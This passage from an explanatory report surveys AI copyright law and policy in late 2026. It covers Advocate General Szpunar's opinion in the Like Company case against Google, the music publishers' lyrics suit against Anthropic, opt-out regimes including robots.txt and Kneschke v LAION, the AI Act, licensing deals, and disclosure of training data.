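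On 3 November 2026 Maciej Szpunar, in *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* (2026), gave the judges his advice. An advocate general proposes a solution independently, and the judges often follow it but do not have to. Szpunar concentrated on the answers. He stressed that the publishers' right protects the form in which an article tells the news, and does not give anyone a monopoly on the news itself. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026) sets out two ways in which a chatbot may infringe the right of reproduction:

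- It reaches the article unlawfully, for example by getting round a paywall or an effective technical barrier against scraping.
- Its answer reuses the article's expression so recognisably and extensively that the user no longer needs to read the original.

If a chatbot's answers systematically reuse articles to this extent, its provider may also infringe the publisher's right to make them available to the public. Szpunar rejected Google's argument that publishers who put articles online for free have implicitly agreed to let chatbots use them. But he thought Like Company's example probably failed his test. An answer that invents a dolphin pool takes less of the article's expression than a faithful summary would, so under this test an inaccurate chatbot can be less likely to infringe than an accurate one.

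The test also gives publishers less protection than they may have hoped for. News sites have lost traffic as AI summaries replace lists of links, according to Reuters' *Setback for Google as EU court adviser warns AI chatbot may breach* (2026). Many readers only want to know what happened, and a short summary of the facts in new words can satisfy them. Szpunar would allow such a summary if the chatbot had lawful access, even if the reader never visits the site, so a publisher could win a case about copied phrasing and still lose most of those readers.

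Schrepel (2026), in *The first AI opinion and the bargaining position it assumes*, criticises the opinion from a competition law perspective. He counts 34 market assumptions in it, 18 without a source. The central assumption is that publishers can bargain with companies such as Google, which no competition authority has found to be true. If he is right, a small publisher may have a right to refuse that it cannot afford to use.

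Szpunar advised the Court to reject the two questions about training as hypothetical. There was no evidence that Google had trained Gemini on Like Company's articles, and he did not consider training an "online use" of a press publication. The European Copyright Society had already warned that the case was "factually murky" and urged caution. Szpunar still gave a view on training, but cautioned that some of his views on hypothetical matters were provisional. He thought the text and data mining exception generally permits training, though not when developers take works from obvious pirate sites, as KIberblick's *EuGH-Gutachten* (2026) explains.

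Scholars had disagreed about whether training needs an exception at all. Bonadio and Guadamuz (2026), in *Preserving balance in the EU digital single market*, a study funded by Google, argue that training encodes statistical patterns and is not in itself reproduction. *Generative AI and the scope of EU copyright law* (2025) argues that it may involve reproduction. Szpunar agreed that using works for training involves reproducing them, but considered the copying generally lawful because of the exception. His view does not necessarily conflict with the Munich ruling, because the court there also accepted that the exception allows copying for analysis and objected to the lyrics that remained in the model. If the Court of Justice follows Szpunar and declines to answer the training questions, its judgment will not settle whether a model that has memorised a work is a copy.

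### Who is responsible for an infringing answer

A chatbot normally reproduces a song only when a user asks for it, so the developer can argue that the user caused the copy. The Munich court held OpenAI responsible because OpenAI had chosen the training data and built the models, and simple requests were enough to produce the lyrics. Szpunar would hold a provider responsible if the infringing use is inherent in its business model, or if the provider has not taken credible and effective measures against that use. KIberblick points out that he did not specify which measures would be enough.

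The same dispute has arisen in the United States, where Concord, Universal and other music publishers sued Anthropic in October 2023. They say that Anthropic trained Claude on lyrics without permission and that Claude then reproduced them for users. The case covers 499 songs, so statutory damages at the maximum rate for wilful infringement would be about $75 million, much less than the *Bartz* settlement. A ruling on responsibility could matter much more to the industry than the damages.

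American law generally requires a direct infringer to have caused the copying by some deliberate act. A shop that provides a photocopier usually does not infringe when a customer copies a book on it. Anthropic relied on this principle early in the case, arguing that the publishers themselves had prompted Claude to produce the lyrics in their complaint. The comparison with a photocopier is weak because the shop's customer brings the book, while Claude's user may supply only a song title. The words come from a model that Anthropic trained on material it selected.

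The publishers also argue that Anthropic is liable for helping its users infringe. Judge Eumi Lee dismissed that claim in March 2025 because the publishers had not adequately alleged that anyone other than their own representatives had obtained lyrics from Claude. The publishers revised the claim, and she allowed it to proceed in October 2025. The court held further hearings in October 2026.

Anthropic had agreed early in the case to keep its safeguards against reproducing lyrics. Under Szpunar's approach, effective safeguards would help a provider avoid responsibility. In an American claim over infringement by users, safeguards could also help the publishers, because a company that builds a filter for song lyrics probably knows that people are asking for them.

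## Opt-outs, licences and disclosure of training data

Most of these lawsuits began after a developer had copied the works. Governments are also deciding what developers must do before they copy works, and can choose from three basic rules.

| Rule | If the owner does nothing | Can the owner refuse? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask first | The developer may not use the work | Yes | Commercial training under current UK and Australian law |
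| Use unless refused | The developer may use it for free | Yes, by opting out | The EU's text and data mining exception |
| Use but pay | The developer may use it and owes a fee | No | A compulsory licence, which Australia has considered |

### Who favours which rule

Most organisations of authors, musicians and publishers want developers to ask permission before using their work. In an October letter to Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, News/Media Alliance (2026) and other groups argued that control over a work is fundamental to copyright, and that owners cannot negotiate a good price once developers are allowed to take the work without permission. Asking first is difficult because a developer would have to contact so many owners.

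An opt-out spares developers most of those negotiations. In *The Battle for Data*, a policy brief funded by Meta, Biga (2026) defends the European opt-out as a compromise, provided that refusals are standardised and machine-readable. He warns that countries with strict rules may end up without models that understand their own language and culture. He also points out that copyright still applies to what a model produces, but this does little for a novelist who fears competition from new books that copy none of her sentences.

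A compulsory licence gives developers certainty and guarantees owners some money, but it takes away the owners' right to refuse. The law firm Thomsons notes in *The copyright dilemma of AI* that such a licence may help owners who want to sell but cannot negotiate for themselves. A milder version is extended collective licensing, in which an organisation that represents many owners can also license the works of owners who never joined, though those owners can usually withdraw.

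In December 2024, the UK government proposed letting AI developers train on copyrighted works unless rights holders opted out, instead of requiring permission first. Only 3% of respondents supported this, according to Computer Weekly's *UK government puts brakes on opt-out copyright exemption for AI* (2026). The figure is a poor measure of public opinion because most responses came from the creative industries and many followed template letters. Some AI developers and researchers also disliked the plan, because other countries would still have had looser rules.

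In March 2026 the government dropped its preference for the opt-out without choosing a replacement. DSIT proposed to gather more evidence and not to intervene in the licensing market for now. Phelan then petitioned Parliament, in *Protect creators' rights*, for a law requiring developers to disclose the protected works they use. Ministers replied in August that they were considering this. By October Caroline Dinenage, chair of the Commons culture committee, was asking which minister was in charge of the subject (House of Commons, *AI and copyright*, 2026).

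The rule in Britain therefore remains that developers must ask permission before training on copyrighted work, but it protects British authors less than it seems to. DSIT expects most training to take place in countries with permissive laws, where the British rule does not apply. The government is also unsure whether looser rules would bring much AI investment to the UK.

Australia has changed direction more than once. According to the industry group AIIA (2025), the government's 2025 consultation paper listed voluntary licensing, a compulsory licence and extended collective licensing. The government had already ruled out a text and data mining exception in October 2025. Stanciuc's *Australia AI copyright fight* (2026) reports that in July 2026 AI companies including Anthropic offered billions of dollars of data-centre investment in return for an exemption. Albanese appeared to refuse. AdNews'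 *Albanese pledges to strengthen copyright laws to protect Australian creatives* (2026) quotes his promise that no company should train AI on Australian work "without the artist's control".

Two months later, reports emerged that ministers were considering legal protection for developers that paid into a fund or signed a set number of deals. Either plan is hard to reconcile with Albanese's promise, since an artist who cannot refuse has little control. The Australian Recording Industry Association responded with a poll of 1,524 adults. *Australians oppose copyright changes for AI training* (Laguilles, 2026) reports that 78% wanted to keep the permission rule and 9% wanted to remove it. The association has an interest in that result, but support for keeping the rule was at least 65% in every age, income and education group.

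On 24 November a parliamentary committee recommended making it "easier and fairer" for creators to get paid, but did not explain how. Bansal (2026), in *AI is learning from creators’ work*, observes that a payment scheme presupposes that training can go ahead, whereas claimants in a class action that the firm Shine Lawyers is investigating would argue that training needed consent. The government expects to publish a draft law in early 2027.

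### How a European opt-out works

The usual tool for the machine-readable opt-out that EU law requires is robots.txt, a small text file that website owners have used since 1994 to tell crawlers which pages to avoid. A newspaper can add two lines asking OpenAI's training crawler, GPTBot, to stay away from the whole site. But an owner has to know each crawler's name or turn all of them away, including search engines. The file also controls only access to pages, not their use, so an owner cannot use it to allow a page to be indexed for search but not used for training.

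Many sites state their refusal only in their terms of use, which people can read but simple software cannot. One of the main questions in *Kneschke v. LAION* was whether that is enough. Robert Kneschke, a German photographer, had licensed a picture to the agency Bigstock, which posted a watermarked copy on its website. Bigstock's terms barred "automated programs" from downloading or scraping its images, according to D Young & Co's *Robert Kneschke v LAION eV*. In 2021 the nonprofit LAION, which was building a free dataset of 5.85 billion images paired with captions, downloaded Bigstock's copy, used software to check that the picture matched its caption and, by its own account, deleted the file. heise online's *Laion versus stock photographer* explains that the dataset contains a link to the picture, not the picture itself.

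The Hamburg appeal court ruled for LAION in December 2025. Its press release, the Hanseatisches Oberlandesgericht's *KI und Urheberrecht* (2025), gives two independent reasons:

- The general exception covered the download. Kneschke could rely on the agency's refusal as if it were his own, but the refusal was not machine-readable.
- The exception for scientific research also covered it, and owners cannot opt out of that one. It made no difference that companies could use the finished dataset, because no company controlled LAION.

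The first reason depends on the date. According to the case summary *Robert Kneschke v. LAION e.V*, the judges found that software in 2021 could not have detected that Bigstock's wording ruled out data mining, which it never mentioned. A language model could easily do so today, so the same wording might now be a valid opt-out. Developers can reply that interpreting the terms of millions of sites costs far more than checking a standard file.

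In *Consent in Crisis* (2024), Shayne Longpre, Robert Mahari and colleagues studied the sites behind C4, a large web dataset that many developers have used. Terms of use restricted crawling for about 45% of its text, but robots.txt fully restricted only about 5%. If terms of use do not count as opt-outs, most of those restrictions have no effect in Europe.

Germany's Federal Court of Justice heard Kneschke's appeal on 3 September 2026, dpa-AFX's *Streit um KI-Datensatz* (2026) reported. The court is due to rule on 17 December, according to Zeitgeistish's *Fotos für KI-Training* (2026).

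### Where an opt-out fails

Suppose a photographer posts a picture of a lighthouse on her own website, with a robots.txt file that disallows AI crawlers. A hotel copies the picture to its site, which has no such file. A crawler that obeys every instruction it finds will skip her site and collect the picture from the hotel's. She can argue that her refusal covers the work wherever it appears, but the developer can answer that it had no way of seeing her refusal. Kneschke could at least rely on his agency's terms, whereas the hotel does not act for the photographer.

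If a rights holder opts out in 2026, her picture may still be in a dataset that a company collected in 2021. A dataset of links, such as LAION's, is less harmful to her, because anyone who wants to train on it has to download the picture again and should then find her refusal. If a dataset contains the files themselves, developers can train on the picture without returning to her site. Opting out also does not change a model that has already trained on the picture.

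Some crawlers also ignore robots.txt. Creative Commons complains of "no respect for existing tools" such as robots.txt in *Key Issues* (2026), a submission to the European Commission. An owner can block a crawler at the server, but only after identifying it, and a crawler can pass itself off as an ordinary browser. American law offers little help. In December 2025 Judge Stein, who is also hearing the *New York Times* case, dismissed a claim by the publisher Ziff Davis that OpenAI, by ignoring robots.txt, had broken the law against bypassing technical protections. He compared the file to a sign asking people to keep off the grass.

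Creative Commons proposes an EU register of opt-outs. If the register could recognise the lighthouse picture itself, a developer could check for an opt-out even when the image came from the hotel's site. The News/Media Alliance calls registers burdensome, and they could well be for a photographer with 50,000 pictures to register.

### The AI Act and new standards

The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose AI models on the European market to have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, including a way to identify and respect opt-outs. This has applied to new models since August 2025, and models already on the market by then have until August 2027. The Commission gained the power to fine providers in August 2026. A voluntary code of practice gives more detail. Companies that sign it, which Meta refused to do, promise to follow robots.txt and to avoid known piracy sites.

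The Act does not create a better way of opting out. The Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes many of the internet's technical standards, set up its AI Preferences group in early 2025 to develop one. The group's drafts would let a site state its preferences on AI training and search separately, either in robots.txt or in a short message sent with each page. The group missed its first target date of August 2025, and Creative Commons still found "no agreed standard" in October 2026.

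Really Simple Licensing, which a group of web publishers and technology companies launched in September 2025, also lets sites set a price. A site links from robots.txt to a file of terms, which might allow free use with credit, charge for each crawl or charge each time a chatbot uses a page in an answer. Reddit and Yahoo were among the first supporters, and version 1.0 followed in December 2025. But publishers earn nothing from these charges unless developers agree to pay, and no major AI developer had signed up at the launch. Both standards attach instructions mainly to websites, so neither would stop a crawler from taking the lighthouse picture from the hotel's website.

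### What developers pay for

Some owners already sell permission. The best-known agreements cover quite different things:

| Agreement | Date | Reported value | What it covers | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shutterstock and OpenAI | July 2023 | Not published | Images, video, music and their descriptions, for training | Six years, to 2029 |
| News Corp and OpenAI | May 2024 | Over $250 million, partly in credits | Display of articles in answers, and use to improve products | Five years, to 2029 |
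| *The New York Times* and Amazon | May 2025 | $20–25 million a year | Training, and excerpts in products such as Alexa | Several years |
| Universal Music and Udio | October 2025 | Not published | Settlement of a lawsuit, and licences for a new music service | Not published |
| Disney and OpenAI | December 2025 | $1 billion investment by Disney | Characters in Sora's videos, but not training | Three years planned; ended in March 2026 |

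Disney's agreement with OpenAI collapsed when OpenAI closed Sora, its video generator. Disney had planned to invest the $1 billion in OpenAI, not pay it as a licence fee. DSIT notes that limited public information makes it hard to assess the effect of licensing deals. Most published deal values come from press reports, and the companies rarely say how much of the money is for training.

### Whether lost licence fees count as harm

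These licensing agreements also matter in American fair use cases, because copyright owners count lost licence fees as harm to the market for their work. Developers call this circular, since a fee is due only if they needed permission, which is what the judge has to decide. If every unpaid fee counted as harm, a critic who quoted two lines of a poem would harm the poet, who could have charged for them.

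Alsup and Chhabria accepted the developers' objection, but Bibas did not, and he counted the potential market for AI training data against Ross. The US Copyright Office took a middle position in 2025, saying that lost fees should count where a licensing market exists or is likely to develop. The appeals court for New York had taken a similar approach in its 1994 decision on Texaco's photocopying of scientific journal articles for its researchers. It counted lost fees because publishers already had a workable system for selling such permission. Stein has to follow that decision, so *The New York Times* can cite its agreement with Amazon as evidence of a market.

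The agreements are limited evidence of a market for permission to train, because a developer might pay for the other things they provide even if training needed no permission. News Corp also supplies OpenAI with current articles to display, Shutterstock delivers organised files with descriptions, and Udio was ending a lawsuit. HarperCollins's 2024 agreement with a technology company is better evidence for owners, because the company reportedly paid $5,000 a book for three years of training, shared equally between author and publisher. If Stein accepts that a market exists, he will still have to decide how much of it is for permission to train.

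The same question arises in Europe under the treaties' three-step test. Szpunar, the advocate general in the *Like Company* case, accepted that a market for training licences exists and that free training would reduce its revenue, but he still found the European exception compatible with the test. The opt-out makes this conclusion easier to defend than it would be in the United States, because a European copyright owner who opts out can then offer a licence.

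### Whether small publishers can bargain

Szpunar thought that publishers would be in "a strong bargaining position", because chatbots need their articles to answer questions about the news. Schrepel replied that bargaining power depends on what each side loses without a deal. Szpunar himself had noted that Google uses the same bots for search and for its chatbot, so a publisher that blocks them may become harder to find in search results. A small news site could lose most of its readers that way, while Google would use another site's article.

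The argument is strongest against Google. OpenAI uses separate crawlers for training and for search, so a publisher can refuse one without affecting its place in Google's results. But OpenAI loses almost nothing when a small publisher refuses. Unlike a local paper, News Corp can offer several famous newspapers at once and can afford a long lawsuit.

Collective licensing is the obvious remedy, but it works only if developers have a reason to negotiate. APRA AMCOS, which licenses music for songwriters in Australia and New Zealand, complained that no major AI platform had asked for an Australian licence in four years. It was campaigning for stronger copyright at the time, but its complaint is consistent with Schrepel's point. Even if a country requires developers to ask permission first, a developer that trains abroad can still choose not to ask.

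### What developers disclose

Bengio and colleagues' estimate that about 60% of datasets had missing or incorrect licences came from the Data Provenance Initiative, a research group led by Longpre and Mahari. The group audited more than 1,800 text datasets, tracing each to its original sources. Popular hosting sites omitted the licence for more than 70% of them, and more than half of the licences they listed were wrong. The 60% figure is therefore only approximate, but missing and incorrect licences were common.

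The audit was also narrower than the interim report suggests. It covered curated datasets used to refine models after their main training, not the huge collections of web pages used in that training. Even correct labels would not have solved the larger problem, because someone who compiles a dataset of news articles can license the compilation but cannot grant rights in articles that belong to newspapers.

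The report's claim that fear of lawsuits makes developers secretive about training data is harder to test. Stanford's Foundation Model Transparency Index scores major developers out of 100 on what they publish about their models. The average rose from 37 in October 2023 to 58 in May 2024, then fell to 41 in December 2025, with training data among the areas where companies disclosed least. Changes to some of the criteria explain part of the fall. But developers had won two fair use rulings in June 2025, and if fear of lawsuits were the main reason for secrecy, those rulings should have made them at least slightly more open. The effect may have been small because appeals were possible and *Bartz* had shown how expensive a pirated source could be.

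California provides clearer evidence of a commercial motive. Since January 2026 its law AB 2013 has required developers of generative AI to publish a summary of their training data, including whether it contains protected works. Elon Musk's xAI sued to stop the law, arguing that its datasets were trade secrets, but in March a federal judge refused to block it. OpenAI and Anthropic complied by publishing general descriptions of their sources, such as public web pages, licensed data and material from users, which don't show whether either company used a particular book.

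The AI Act's summaries must be more specific. Under the Commission's template, a developer must name the large public datasets it used and list the web domains it scraped most heavily, normally the top 10% by amount of content. It does not have to list individual works. A newspaper can probably find out whether a developer scraped its site, but the lighthouse photographer probably cannot, because her site is small and the hotel's may not be on the list either.

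Safety researchers need different information than copyright owners do. Someone who wants to know why a model gives dangerous chemical advice needs to search the training data itself, and a list of domains is of limited use. The nonprofit Allen Institute for AI publishes the full training data of its OLMo models, so publishing it is technically possible. But the institute does not sell a leading chatbot and has less to lose to competitors.
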